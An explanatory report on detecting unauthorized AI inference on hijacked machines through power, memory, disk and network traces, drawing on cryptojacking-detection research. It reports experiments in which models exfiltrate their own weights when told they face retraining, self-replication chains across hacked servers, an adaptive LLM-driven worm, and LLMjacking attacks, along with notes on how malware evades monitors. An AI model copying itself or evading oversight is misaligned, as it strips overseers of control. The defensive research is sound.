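# Detecting unauthorized AI model inference from a machine's power, memory and files

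## How a language model runs on a machine and what it leaves to observe

Unauthorized inference means using a trained AI model to produce outputs on a computer whose owner has not agreed to it. The model's user might be a person who has broken into the machine, malware that brings a model with it, or an AI system that has copied itself onto a computer outside its developer's control, which researchers call self-exfiltration.

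A large language model fills gigabytes of memory, draws noticeable power while it runs and usually leaves large files behind, so in principle someone could detect it from these traces. Most research on reading them grew out of related problems: detecting illicit cryptocurrency mining, detecting AI training that a government or cloud company wants to know about, and spying on models the attacker already knows a good deal about. How much of that work carries over depends on what inference physically does to a machine, which is easiest to see by following one request through a model on a local computer.

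### Weights on disk

Physically, a model is a very long list of numbers, its weights, which training has fixed. Their size follows from a short formula:

bytes of weights = parameters × bits per weight ÷ 8

A model's parameter count is the number of weights it has. A model with 27 billion weights takes up 54 GB at 16 bits per weight, a common format for release, and 13.5 GB at 4 bits. Storing weights with fewer bits is called quantization. It reduces quality somewhat, but it lets people fit large models onto ordinary machines.

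Real files are somewhat bigger. Willison (2026), in *Qwen3.6-27B*, gives 55.6 GB for the full version of a 27-billion-parameter model from the Chinese developer Qwen and 16.8 GB for a 4-bit version. The full version is slightly bigger than calculated mostly because "27 billion" is a rounded number. The 4-bit file uses nearly 5 bits per weight because such formats also store scaling factors and keep some weights at higher precision. On the first run, the software downloaded that 4-bit file to a cache folder under the user's home directory. The file stays there after the program stops and is the only trace in this sequence that somebody could find a week later.

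### Loading

*UMLoad* (Wang, Yang and Chen, 2026) describes three steps that the common open-source programs for running models share. First, the program reads the weight file from disk into the page cache, the part of main memory where the operating system keeps recently read files. It then allocates memory on the GPU, the graphics chip that does most of the arithmetic, and copies the weights there. Finally, it reserves more GPU memory for the working data of inference. For the 4-bit model above, these steps produce about 17 GB of disk reads, a similar volume of traffic between main memory and the GPU, and a jump in GPU memory use that lasts as long as the model stays loaded.

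On some machines, including Apple's M-series computers, the CPU and GPU share one pool of memory, so the weights don't need to be copied from one to the other. Wang and colleagues found that standard software copies them anyway, briefly doubling the memory needed for a model with 3.7 GB of weights. Their replacement loader skips the copy, and its peak memory use is within 2% of the file's size. A software update could therefore eliminate the doubled peak.

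Starting a language model mostly uses the CPU, the machine's ordinary processor. In *Breaking the Ice*, Kabakibo, Trivedi and Wang (2026) timed vLLM, a widely used inference program, on an NVIDIA H100, a data-centre GPU. A 3-billion-parameter model took about 20 seconds to become ready, and the GPU's speed was the limiting factor only in the last two of six stages. In a run with another small model, at least one CPU core was always fully busy, but rarely more than two were. Loading the model took only 7 to 10% of the total time, and much of the rest was spent importing libraries and compiling code.

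Vadari (2026), in *The Model Parking Tax*, recorded an H100 GPU's power once a second while a 7-billion-parameter model loaded. Power stayed at the idle level of about 71 W for 22 seconds, then spiked for three seconds as the weights arrived on the GPU, peaking at 124 W. It then settled at about 121 W, although the model was not running inference.

The extra 50 W is not a very useful sign of a dormant model. It appears whenever any program opens a working session on the GPU, because the chip then raises its clock speed and holds it there. Vadari filled 16 GB of the same GPU's memory with a blank allocation and measured a draw within 0.03 W of the real model's. Across four types of GPU, filling more memory changed idle power by less than a watt. A power reading can therefore show that some program has the GPU open, but not that the program is a language model, let alone how big it is.

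### Prefill and decode

When a request arrives, the software splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model first processes all the prompt's tokens in parallel, a phase called prefill. It then generates the answer one token at a time in a phase called decode, and each new token requires another pass through the weights.

The two phases strain different parts of the chip. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) explains this with the roofline model, a standard way to bound a chip's speed:

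achievable speed = the smaller of P and B × I

P is the chip's peak arithmetic rate, B is its memory bandwidth (how many bytes it can fetch per second), and I is the number of operations the workload performs per byte fetched. *The Illusion of Power Capping in LLM Decode* (Ma, Afzal et al., 2026) gives a P of 989 trillion operations per second and a B of 4.8 trillion bytes per second for an NVIDIA H200. Dividing P by B gives about 206 operations per byte. Any workload with a lower I leaves arithmetic units idle while data arrives.

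Decode for a single user performs about one operation per byte fetched, because a 16-bit weight occupies two bytes and takes part in one multiplication and one addition. That is far below the level at which arithmetic becomes the limit. In prefill, the chip fetches the same weight once and applies it to every token in the prompt, so a thousand tokens bring the ratio near a thousand, and arithmetic does become the limit. *A Systematic Characterization of LLM Inference on GPUs* (Wang, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) reports a drop in the same direction on an A100, an older data-centre GPU. The feed-forward layers, which hold most of a typical model's weights, went from about 95 operations per byte in prefill to about 8 in decode. However, *SPAD* (2025) shows that memory bandwidth matters more in prefill when the prompt is very short, and that decode shifts towards the arithmetic limit when the machine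 serves many requests at once, since all of them share each fetched weight.

Someone watching the machine would see a great deal of internal data traffic. Willison's 4-bit model generated 25.6 tokens per second. If each token requires reading nearly all the weights in a 16.8 GB file, about 430 GB moves from memory to the processor every second, while the answer adds perhaps a hundred bytes of text per second to network traffic. Mixture-of-experts models move less data for their size because they send each token through only a few of their parts. Qwen3-30B-A3B, one of the models that Wang and colleagues tested, keeps 30.5 billion parameters in memory and uses 3.3 billion of them per token.

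Power usually follows the same division, running high for a short time during prefill and then lower for much longer during decode. In *The Cost of Context*, Ruf and Detyniecki (2026) gave an 8-billion-parameter model on an A100 a prompt of about 112,000 tokens. The model read it in 3.5 seconds using 1,005 joules, an average of about 284 W, close to the level where that chip's power stopped rising. In *AIMeter* (2025), prefill on a similar GPU peaked nearly 90 W above decode. Ma and colleagues measured 147 to 292 W during decode alone on an H200, which is rated at 700 W, though the draw approached that rating when a large batch of requests ran to long answers. Decode still uses most of the energy because it lasts so much longer. In A100 tests by Wang and colleagues, a 256-token answer took roughly 440 joules, and lengthening the prompt from 16 to 2,048 tokens made almost no difference.

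Zhan, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing is Free, Speaking is Not*, did not find this two-level pattern on small hardware. They ran models that read both images and text on a laptop GPU and on a Jetson, a low-power board for robots and similar devices. On the Jetson, a one-billion-parameter model averaged 14.6 W when its answers were about 400 tokens long and 14.8 W when they were three tokens long, even though a three-token answer is nearly all prefill. The similarity may be partly due to the set-up, since the board was in a 15 W power mode with its clocks fixed, which leaves little room for a spike. Even so, a detector that looks for the two-level pattern could miss a model on a device like this.

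On small machines, the remaining signal is the difference in power draw between idle and busy. *Energy Efficiency of Locally Deployed LLMs* (2026) reports that a consumer GPU drew 12 to 26 W at idle and, under load, averaged from 63 W with a half-billion-parameter model to 130 W with a 7-billion-parameter model. A video game would also cause an increase of that size.

### The key-value cache

During prefill the model computes two sets of numbers for every token, a key and a value, in each layer that uses attention (the mechanism by which one token draws on earlier ones). Later tokens need these numbers again, so the software keeps them in memory instead of recomputing them. This store is the key-value cache, and it grows with the length of the text. *The KV Cache Is the New Memory Wall* (2026) gives its size for one sequence:

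cache bytes = 2 × layers × key-value heads × head dimension × bytes per number × tokens

The heads are parallel copies of the attention mechanism, and the head dimension is the length of each key or value. Llama-3-70B has 80 layers, 8 key-value heads and a head dimension of 128. At two bytes per number, its cache takes 327,680 bytes per token, or 42 GB for a text of 128,000 tokens.

Newer designs need less cache per token. Qwen's model card for its 27-billion-parameter model lists 64 layers, of which only 16 use full attention, with 4 key-value heads of dimension 256. The same formula gives 65,536 bytes per token. At the model's native limit of 262,144 tokens, the cache would still reach about 17 GB, more than the 13.5 GB of weights at 4 bits. The cache also grows with the number of simultaneous users. *MosaicKV* (2026) puts the cache of an 8-billion-parameter model with eight requests of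 128,000 tokens each at 128 GB, eight times the size of the model's weights.

With vLLM, neither the initial amount of memory in use nor its growth during a conversation is a dependable way to recognise a model. As Kabakibo and colleagues describe, vLLM makes a trial run at start-up, measures its peak memory use and assigns the remaining available GPU memory to the cache in advance. A small model and a large one can therefore occupy nearly the same amount of GPU memory, and the total may stay the same throughout a conversation.

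### How training differs

Training starts with the same forward pass through the weights as inference. A backward pass then computes gradients, which indicate how each weight should change to reduce the model's error, and an update writes the new values. Inference computes no gradients and leaves the weights unchanged.

The backward pass takes about twice the arithmetic of the forward pass. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, conclude that training needs about three times the energy of inference for the same number of tokens, and they treat this as a physical constraint that disguising the workload cannot remove. The argument is good, but a power meter doesn't measure how many tokens were processed, and a GPU processing long prompts all day can draw as much power as one training a model. Traffic between chips is another clue. Scher and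 Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, point out that large training runs must share gradients among thousands of chips, whereas inference can run on separate small groups of chips that exchange very little data.

Gradients, weight updates and heavy traffic between chips are signs of training, and they help little in finding a hidden model that only answers prompts, because inference lacks them. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier, a program that assigns workloads to types, has as its main output a label of "training" or "not training". Inference belongs in the second class, along with cryptocurrency mining and video rendering, so the classifier would be scored as correct for labeling a running stolen chatbot "not training".

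### Who is looking, and for what

The owner of a machine can observe more of its activity than anyone else. They can search the disk for weight files, list running programs, inspect memory and read telemetry, which is the machine's own measurements of its power, temperature and memory use. On NVIDIA hardware, a software library called NVML provides these measurements. All of these checks may be unreliable if an intruder controls the machine, because their results pass through it.

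In the set-up that Rahman and Tajdari describe, a cloud customer controls the programs, while the cloud operator controls the hardware, the host operating system and the hypervisor, the layer that divides one physical machine among customers. The operator can read power and GPU counters, which an intruder inside a customer's rented machine cannot easily alter. Reading the customer's files or memory, however, exposes private data and proprietary models. The operator also has no particular reason to know which programs the customer meant to run.

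An outside inspector, such as one checking compliance with a treaty, starts with the least information. The party running the hardware is the suspect and can falsify whatever its software reports. Scher and Thiergart think classification from power and similar measures is probably easy to fool here. They suggest giving inspectors temporary access to the code so they can record how approved workloads look and later flag any departure. They are concerned with states that hide training runs. The idea is more practical for detecting unauthorized inference, because the machine's owner is usually the victim and would willingly provide such a baseline.

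These observers can be after four different things, and published results often blur them:

- whether a model is running at all;
- whether the work is inference or training;
- which model it is;
- whether the owner has permitted it.

Power, memory use and processor load mainly help show whether a model is running. Research on hidden training focuses on distinguishing training from other workloads. Identifying the model takes more specific evidence, such as the weight file itself or a fingerprint, which is a property of the weights or outputs that marks one model and its descendants. None of this evidence shows whether the use is authorized. If an employee and an intruder each run the same weight file on the same workstation, with the same software and prompts, memory use and power draw are the same. Telling them apart requires knowing what was supposed to be running there.

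## Cases and experiments in which models ran on stolen computers

Models do run on computers whose owners never agreed to it, though mostly not in the way that headlines about escaping AI suggest. Public reports up to the end of November 2026 cover four situations, and each leaves something different on the victim's machine. (An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download.)

| Situation | Weights on the victim's machine | Inference on the victim's machine | Public evidence |
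| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A model escapes its developer | New files | Yes | No confirmed case outside tests |
| Malware carries or installs an open-weight model | New files | Yes | Controlled experiments |
| An intruder uses an inference server that the owner already runs | The owner's own files | Yes, on top of normal use | Cases on decoys and exposed servers |
| An agent controls the machine but calls a model elsewhere | None | None | Observed attacks |

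Searching the disk for weights, or monitoring power and memory, could help find an escaped model or malware that carries its own model. These checks help much less when someone hijacks a server that already runs a model, because the files, software and loaded model are supposed to be there. If the model runs elsewhere, there is no inference on the victim's machine to detect.

### Breakout and full escape

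News coverage in 2026 used the word "escape" for several kinds of event. *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity* (Sourbut, 2026) distinguishes breaking into other people's systems, breaking out of containment, full escape, and insider infiltration. As of 9 October 2026, when the paper was written, breaking in and breaking out had happened, while full escape and insider infiltration remained hypothetical.

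For detection, the difference between breakout and full escape is where the weights are. A model that breaks out gets past the restrictions on what it can reach, but it can keep running on its developer's servers and send commands to other machines. The owner of one of those machines might find strange logins and new files, but not a model. After a full escape, the weights are on a computer outside the developer's control, and running the model there leaves traces on disk, in memory and in power use.

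Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic*, used the word "escape" for the July 2026 intrusion by OpenAI's models into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In Sourbut's terms, the intrusion was both a break-in and a breakout. On 30 November, Miner (2026), in *"The AI Escaped" Is Four Different Stories*, sorted the year's headlines into exploited containment (the Hugging Face case), a misconfigured evaluation involving Anthropic, misplaced trust in the host machine involving the coding tool Cursor, and a controlled study with decoys. No model copied its own weights out in any of these cases.

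No self-exfiltration by a model had been publicly confirmed by the end of November 2026. This is only mildly reassuring, because a copy that nobody noticed would not have been reported.

*Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which Claude 3 Opus, an Anthropic model from 2024, exfiltrated its weights in 35 to 80% of trials after researchers trained it on documents indicating that it would be retrained to comply with harmful requests. The rate was 0.5% in the control condition. The UK's AI Security Institute saw no spontaneous attempts at self-replication in its evaluations up to 2025, although models' measured ability to self-replicate rose from 5% to 60% in two years. The attempts seem to depend on quite specific circumstances, at least in the models these groups tested.

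### Copying a model onto a hacked machine

Air and colleagues work at Palisade Research, an organisation that studies dangerous AI capabilities. In their experiments, the prompt told the model to break into a particular server and install a working copy there, so the experiments tested whether the model could do this, not whether it would choose to. A full copy consisted of the weights, the inference software and the harness, the program that lets a model run commands and use tools. A run counted as a success only if the new copy answered requests.

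Most runs used two containers, which are isolated software environments, on one GPU server. One held the attacking model and the other was the target. The Claude and GPT models could not copy themselves because their developers keep the weights, so they installed the weights of Qwen3.5-122B-A10B instead. The percentages leave out runs in which the model refused the task.

| Model | Hardware it ran on | Runs without refusal | Working copies |
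| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3.6-27B | One A100 | 48 | 16 (33%) |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | Two H100s | 47 | 9 (19%) |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | One A100 | 31 | 4 (13%) |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | One A100 | 25 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Developer's servers | 36 | 29 (81%) |
| GPT-5.4 | Developer's servers | 36 | 12 (33%) |

The smaller Qwen3.6-27B may not be better at this than the 122-billion-parameter model. With so few runs, the 95% confidence intervals are about 22 to 47% for the smaller model and 10 to 33% for the larger one, and the two used different harnesses. The larger model's result also reflects its refusals, in 77 of 124 runs. The improvement between generations is much too large to be chance. Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, made 2 working copies in 36 runs, while a successor released nine months later made 29 in 36.

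Failed runs are also useful for designing detectors, because they leave different evidence depending on where they stop. Qwen3.6-27B gained full control of the target in 28 runs and copied the weights onto it in 27, but only 16 of those copies ran. On the other 11 targets, a disk search would have found a complete language model, but a power meter would have detected no inference because none took place. Claude Opus 4.5 failed later in the process. It copied the weights in 32 runs and launched the inference software in 26, but only 6 of the copies answered a request. In the other 20, an owner could have found the weight files and evidence of the launch, but no generated text.

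Air and colleagues also tried a chain of copies outside the containers. They rented four virtual machines in Canada, the United States, Finland and India, each with a data-centre GPU with 80 GB of memory, and gave Qwen3.6-27B a single prompt on the first. The model broke into the second machine and started a copy there, which did the same to the third, and the next copy did the same to the fourth. The three hops took 2 hours and 41 minutes without human help. The researchers then stopped the experiment, with the last copy still working. This shows that a chain is possible, but not that it is likely. When the team repeatedly tested later hops in containers, using the 122-billion-parameter model, 9% of attempts succeeded at the second hop and 6% at the third.

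If the experiment used the full release of Qwen3.6-27B, which is 55.6 GB, the chain's three copies came to about 167 GB, an average of nearly 140 megabits per second over the 2 hours and 41 minutes. The actual transfers must have been faster, because the break-ins and the start-up of each copy also took time. Such a transfer would stand out on a home or small-office connection but would be fairly normal in a data centre that handles AI models.

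The copies of the larger Qwen model were about 119 GB each, or just under 8 bits per weight. A target therefore needed that much free disk space and enough GPU memory to load the model. Air and colleagues think that finding machines that have a GPU and can be broken into is probably the main obstacle to replication on the real internet. Defenders also have fewer machines to watch, since only some can host such a model. That could change, because both of the smaller Qwen3.6 models are below 40 billion parameters, which the research group Epoch AI treats as the limit for a top consumer graphics card. A gaming PC could therefore be a target as well as a server.

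Air and colleagues list four signals that a model produces when it sets up a copy on another machine: large file transfers, unusual GPU activity, new inference processes and network scanning. They expect all four to be hard to use. The models transferred and set up the copies differently from run to run, so a rule that matches one command or folder would miss many of them. In some runs the model downloaded the weights from Hugging Face, so there was no transfer between the two machines to detect. Large downloads and new inference servers are also routine wherever people work with AI.

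Timing is another difficulty. Each copy took 30 to 60 minutes to make, while Air and colleagues cite a median of 10 days for a company to detect an intrusion. The comparison is a little unfair, because the 10 days cover intrusions of every kind, most of which don't involve moving 100 GB of data. The experiments didn't test whether a detector could do better, because the targets had no intrusion detection. They also had no other layers of defence, and each had one deliberately simple weakness, so the success rates would presumably be lower against a well-defended server.

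### A worm that runs its own model

A computer worm is malware that copies itself from machine to machine. Older worms carried a fixed set of attacks, and people could stop them by patching the flaws those attacks relied on. In *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) describe a worm they built that uses an open-weight language model to work out an approach for each machine it reaches. The team, led from the University of Toronto, tested it on an isolated virtual network and withheld many implementation details.

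The network had 33 hosts, including Linux servers, Windows machines and small internet-connected devices, and the researchers gave each of them common real-world weaknesses. They ran the experiment 15 times, for seven days each, with no human involvement. On average the worm gained elevated access to 23.1 hosts and installed itself on 20.4, or 62% of the network. The longest line of descent was seven generations. (The paper also says that the worm exploited 73.8% of the network, but 23.1 of 33 is 70%. The higher figure appears to be the number of exploited hosts divided by the 31.3 vulnerabilities that the worm identified on average.)

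As with Palisade's targets, researchers had made these machines vulnerable, so the rates don't estimate how much of a real company's network the worm would take over. Patching known flaws may protect less than it used to, because the worm read public advisories and used them to exploit three vulnerabilities that became public after its model's training data ended.

The worm's model fits on a single GPU. When the worm takes over a machine with a suitable GPU, it installs a copy of the model there. Machines without one run only the worm's other software and send their prompts to an infected GPU machine. An infected camera or office server may therefore hold no weights and do no inference, even though the whole worm runs on stolen hardware. A detector based on power or memory could find the worm only on its GPU machines.

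Those machines should be easier to notice than one person's private chatbot. A machine that runs the model for several infected devices has a busier GPU, and those devices keep connecting to it over the network. An owner who found one could trace the connections to the devices that depend on it. But removing that machine would not stop the whole worm, because every infected GPU machine has its own copy of the model.

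The researchers deliberately left out features that would make the worm harder to detect. It was "not designed or instructed to cover its tracks" or to reduce its network traffic, and it had no tools for doing so. The worm used its victims' GPUs, showing that malware can sustain itself on stolen inference, as Palisade's chain does on a smaller scale. Neither team set out to measure how visible that inference would be to a machine's owner.

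### Inference servers that the owner already runs

An intruder can avoid most of the trouble of copying a model onto a machine by finding one that already has a model. Security companies call stealing access to someone else's language model "LLMjacking". The practice began with stolen passwords for paid cloud services and has since spread to models that organisations run themselves.

*LLMjacking evolved* (Clark, 2026) describes a case that the security company Sysdig observed on 12 June 2026. Somebody was using a badly configured Ollama server to supply the model for an automated hacking tool. Ollama is a popular program for running models locally, and it requires no password by default, so anyone who can reach the server over the internet can use it. The first session lasted about eight and a half hours. Two days later, the same tool connected again for three sessions totalling about six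 and a half hours.

All the tool's targets were private practice systems, and its instructions changed during the day, which suggests that its developer was still working on it. Clark leaves open whether the tool's purpose was legitimate, but using the server without permission was not legitimate. The tool requested at least seven models. Three were commercial models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google that an Ollama server does not hold, so the developer had apparently connected software written for paid services to a free server.

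The security company Zenity recorded three similar operators on its honeypots, decoy systems that look like unprotected servers. One sent a 140,000-character prompt with instructions for an autonomous hacking agent and directed the agent at a real French auction site. Zenity blocked the attempt before it finished. Another sent definitions for 150 hacking tools but named no target. The third used OpenAI's coding agent Codex with instructions that seemed intended for reverse-engineering websites.

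Zenity could read all this because such servers don't store the conversation between requests. The agent has to send its instructions, its list of tools and the conversation so far with every request, and the server's owner can see them in plain text. Zenity suggests looking for very large requests, long lists of tools, and requests for models that the server doesn't have. The contents of requests are much better evidence than any physical trace, because they show what the inference was for and often that the owner could not have wanted it.

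Physical traces are weak evidence here, as they are when an employee and an intruder use the same workstation, but the amount and timing of the work can differ from normal use. Eight and a half hours of requests would show up in the power use of a server that normally sits idle at night, but might not on one that is busy around the clock.

Long prompts could be another clue. At a typical four characters per token, 140,000 characters come to about 35,000 tokens, so a hijacking agent should cause heavier prefill than a person typing short questions. Zenity's report has no power measurements to test this. The clue may also be unreliable, because a server can store the result of processing a repeated prompt and skip most of the work next time, and legitimate coding agents send long prompts too.

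Clark points out that an exposed server is usually unmonitored, and that an owner who did look would see only higher processor use and an open network port. Researchers have counted roughly 175,000 Ollama servers reachable from the internet, in more than 130 countries. The count covers exposed servers, whether or not anyone has abused them.

Counts of attacks on decoys have a similar problem. Techzine's *First large scale LLMjacking generates tens of thousands of attacks* reports 35,000 sessions on decoys run by the company Pillar Security between December 2025 and January 2026. SecurityWeek's *LLMs in Attacker Crosshairs, Warns Threat Intel Firm* reports more than 91,000 sessions on decoys run by another company, GreyNoise, between October 2025 and January 2026. These figures show that many people are looking for exposed models, but they don't measure how much inference anyone stole, since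 a session may only be a probe to see whether a server answers.

### The "Skynet mode" report

In October 2026, several outlets reported on an attack tool with a "Skynet" mode, named after the hostile AI in the *Terminator* films. The story came from a report that Symantec's Threat Hunter Team published on 21 October (Poireault, 2026, *Symantec Uncovers AI Agent Hijacking Models for Autonomous Attacks*). The researchers, Priti More and Susmit Yenkar, had set up a decoy AI service (Markovic, 2026, *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims' expense*). That summer, the tool's operators sent the decoy their complete instructions, apparently believing that it was a real model.

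The operators named one part of those instructions "Skynet." It told the model to use its tools without asking for permission and to keep looking for new machines to install cryptocurrency miners on. The instructions allowed up to 100,000 steps without human approval. People had built this tool to run on other people's models, and no AI system had escaped. Symantec's decoy did not carry out any of the instructions, so the report shows only what the operators wanted to happen.

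The decoy received more than 127,000 requests from outside during the monitoring period. Most were searches for available models, attempts to use stolen access keys, or probes for exposed configuration files, all unrelated to this tool.

If the tool worked as planned, it would have two kinds of victim. The owner of the hijacked server would pay for the inference, while the owners of the machines the tool broke into would find a cryptocurrency miner and no language model. Detecting the miner would reveal the intrusion but would not lead directly to the model that had planned it. Likewise, someone who found unusual activity on the inference server could not tell from its power use that the model was attacking other people's machines.

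### When the model runs elsewhere

Attackers with stolen passwords and access keys run models in the cloud company's data centre, using the victim's account. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026) describes attacks that cost victims hundreds of thousands of dollars in fraudulent cloud bills. According to TechRadar's *Hackers are using 'LLMjacking attacks' to hijack company AI usage*, the thieves use the access to run their own AI workloads and set up proxy services. Because the models don't run on the victim's own computers, measuring those computers would add nothing to the evidence in the bill and the account's usage records.

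An attacker can also use a remote model to control a compromised machine. Clark mentions a May 2026 intrusion in which an AI agent started from one software flaw and reached an internal database in four moves. Sysdig could observe the agent's actions but not the model behind them, which ran elsewhere. A breakout would look the same to the owner of the compromised machine, and the worm also uses a remote model on infected devices that have no suitable GPU. Logins, commands and network connections can still expose the intruder.

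A connection that looks like a request to a language model does not prove that a model is involved. Akamai, an internet infrastructure and security company, found malware that hid its communications among ordinary requests to language model services by contacting its operators through a web address that looked like part of a chatbot service. Akamai's investigators had expected to find another program that used a model to write code for the victim's machine.

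## What the detection of illicit cryptocurrency mining shows

Cryptojacking means mining cryptocurrency on someone else's computer without permission. Of the problems defenders have studied for years, it is probably the closest to unauthorized inference, because in both cases the intruder wants to keep using the machine's processing power. Google Cloud's *Protecting customers against cryptomining threats with VM Threat Detection* reported that intruders had mined cryptocurrency on 86% of compromised cloud machines.

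To mine cryptocurrency, a computer runs a fixed calculation, called a hash function, on one input after another until an output meets a target. Miners compete to find such an output first, and their chance of winning is proportional to the number of hashes they compute. A single machine rarely wins, so most miners join a pool, a server that hands out work and shares the rewards. A mining program therefore repeats one calculation continuously and stays in contact with a pool, and detectors rely on one or both of these behaviors.

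### Hardware performance counters

A hardware performance counter is a register in a chip that counts low-level events, such as memory reads. In *Detecting Covert Cryptomining using HPC*, Gangwal, Piazzetta and colleagues (2019) reasoned that a program that repeats one algorithm millions of times should produce these events in recognisable proportions. They recorded 28 kinds of event ten times a second for 30 seconds, including a few that the operating system counts rather than the chip. For each kind they computed 12 statistics, such as the mean and variance. They then gave the resulting 336 numbers to a random forest, a classifier that combines the votes of many decision trees.

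The test, run on two laptops, covered 11 cryptocurrencies and 11 fairly demanding ordinary tasks, including video calls, 3D rendering and a game. The classifier was right 100% of the time on one laptop and 99.9% on the other, and recordings of only five seconds worked almost as well. Accuracy was still at least 99.7% when the Bitcoin recordings used for testing came from a different mining program than those used for training. That makes sense, because every Bitcoin miner has to compute the same function.

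Gangwal and colleagues tested the classifier under favourable conditions. They restarted the laptop before each recording, left out the program's start-up and recorded one program at a time. The same 11 ordinary tasks appeared in training and testing, so the results give little indication of how often the classifier would flag an innocent program it had not been trained on. Half of the recordings were of mining, whereas on a real computer almost none would be.

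The profiles also depended on the processor. A profile from one laptop worked on another machine with the same processor but was useless on a machine with a different one. Gangwal and colleagues consider this manageable, since manufacturers release a limited number of processors and someone could profile each one.

A bigger limitation is that these counters were on the CPU, while language models usually run on GPUs. *Behavior-Based Detection of GPU Cryptojacking* (Tanana, 2024) describes work by Pott and colleagues, who detected CPU mining this way with 96% accuracy, then showed that CPU counters are not sufficient to detect GPU mining.

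### Magnetic fields from the GPU

Xiao, Li and colleagues (2023), in *MagTracer*, built a GPU mining detector that needs no access to the computer's software. They attached a magnetic sensor costing about $3 to the outside of the case to pick up the field around the GPU's power cables. An intruder with full control of the computer can change the sensor's readings only by changing the work the GPU does.

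On a GTX 1080 Ti, a consumer GPU, the field during mining had a distinct peak at about 1.5 kHz. Four comparison tasks, including deep learning training and 3D graphics, did not produce it. Xiao and colleagues traced the peak to the way a GPU works through hashes in batches, with a pulse of current for each batch. The rate of the pulses follows from the chip's specifications:

hashes per batch = multiprocessors × registers per multiprocessor ÷ registers per hash

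pulses per second = hashes per second ÷ hashes per batch

A multiprocessor is one of the GPU's computing units, and its registers hold the numbers it is working on. The GTX 1080 Ti has 28 multiprocessors with 65,535 registers each. If one hash takes 80 registers, a batch holds about 22,400 hashes, given that the chip schedules them in groups of 32. At 33 million hashes per second, the GPU produces 1,473 pulses per second, one per batch. A defender doesn't know which algorithm an intruder will run, so MagTracer accepts a range of frequencies, 827 to 1,628 Hz for this GPU.

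The detector splits one second of signal into 75 pieces and finds the most prominent peak in each. A classifier then uses how many peaks fall within the expected range, how prominent they are and how closely the pieces resemble one another.

The MagTracer test was much harder than the one with the laptops because it included 14 GPU models and 80 ordinary tasks, 36 of which kept the GPU more than 99% busy. MagTracer detected 98.6% of the mining samples and wrongly flagged 0.31% of the others, with a maximum of 0.69% on any one GPU. In a room with more than 30 servers, it still detected 97.4%. It did less well on unfamiliar hardware. After training on the GTX 1080 Ti alone, it detected an average of 83.3% on the other 13 models and only 49% on one of them.

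Each sample lasts one second, so even a low false-positive rate produces many false alarms. If the detector judged every second separately, a machine running ordinary tasks of this kind around the clock would set off about 270 false alarms a day. A practical system would presumably wait for several detections in a row before raising an alarm.

### Scanning memory from beneath a virtual machine

A cloud company can look for miners from the hypervisor, the software that runs its customers' virtual machines. Google Cloud's *VM Threat Detection overview* describes a service that reads the memory of a running virtual machine without pausing it or installing anything inside. The service scans each machine just after its creation and then every 30 minutes. Malware inside the machine has little chance to interfere because the scanner runs outside it.

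The service has two main rules for detecting mining. One compares hashes of a running program's memory with a list taken from known mining software. A hash in this sense is a short fingerprint of some data, though mining uses the same kind of function for a different purpose. The other rule searches memory for patterns such as the numerical constants in mining algorithms. An attacker can easily rename a program, but can't change these constants without making the miner compute wrong answers and earn nothing.

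Google publishes no detection rate or false-positive rate for the service. Google left it off by default at launch to avoid false positives, according to The Record's *Google Cloud adds new cryptomining threat detection capability*. Scans now start automatically for organisations on the Premium tier of Google's security product. This suggests that false alarms have not been a serious problem, but it is weaker evidence than a measured rate.

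The service mostly recognises mining software for Linux, has limited coverage of Windows, and doesn't support machines with Arm processors. It also cannot scan Google's Confidential VMs, because their memory is encrypted to keep Google from reading it.

### Processor telemetry in security software

Microsoft and Intel have put a version of the performance-counter method into ordinary PCs. Since 2021, Microsoft's Defender security software has been able to use Intel Threat Detection Technology, which reads the counters in Intel processors. According to Microsoft, repeated mathematical operations trigger a signal when their use passes a threshold, and a machine learning model then checks whether the pattern resembles mining.

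Microsoft's *Hardware-based threat defense against increasingly complex cryptojackers* (2022) describes malware that loaded its mining code into Notepad, the Windows text editor. Processor use jumped to its maximum and stayed there. Microsoft Defender blocked the program after combining the processor readings with other evidence, such as signs that one program had inserted code into another. A text editor running at full load is suspicious whatever it is computing, so this part of the reasoning would also apply to a hidden language model.

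Nearly a billion PCs can use the method, according to Intel, and Microsoft turns the feature on by default. In July 2022, Defender was finding cryptojackers that abused legitimate Windows programs on more than 200,000 devices a day. That number includes detections by all of Defender's methods, so it doesn't show how many depended on the processor readings.

Neither Intel's nor Microsoft's descriptions of the technology include a detection rate or false-positive rate for mining. Intel advertises a 93% detection rate for ransomware, based on a study it commissioned. Microsoft lists server processors and Windows Server as unsupported, which excludes much of the hardware on which an intruder would most want to run a large model.

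### Miners that slow down

A common criticism of these detectors is that a miner can run below full speed (throttling) or mix in other work to blur its signature. *Dynamic Graph-based Fingerprinting of In-browser Cryptomining* (2025) makes this criticism of detectors that rely on processor and memory use. Gangwal and colleagues had already argued that both tactics produce fewer hashes and therefore less income. They assumed an attacker who wants to maximise profit, but accepted that restricted mining may be a limitation of their method.

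Attackers throttle their miners even though a slower miner earns less per hour. Park, Kim and colleagues (2025) note in *CryptoGuard* that recent malware throttles itself to stay below detection thresholds. When they ran throttled miners beside web servers and databases, the miners used about as much processor time as the legitimate programs, and sometimes less. They also mention a cryptojacker called WatchDog that went unnoticed for two years. A slow miner that lasts two years can easily earn more than a fast one removed within a week, so attackers may throttle to increase their profit.

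Park and colleagues tested how much throttling affects detection, using 123 working samples of real mining malware. A rule that flagged any process using more than 10% of the processor caught 74% of the recordings from one group of malware and 68% from the other. Their detector, which examined system calls (a program's requests to the operating system), caught 92% and 98% respectively. Throttling lowers a program's processor use but has less effect on what it requests from the operating system.

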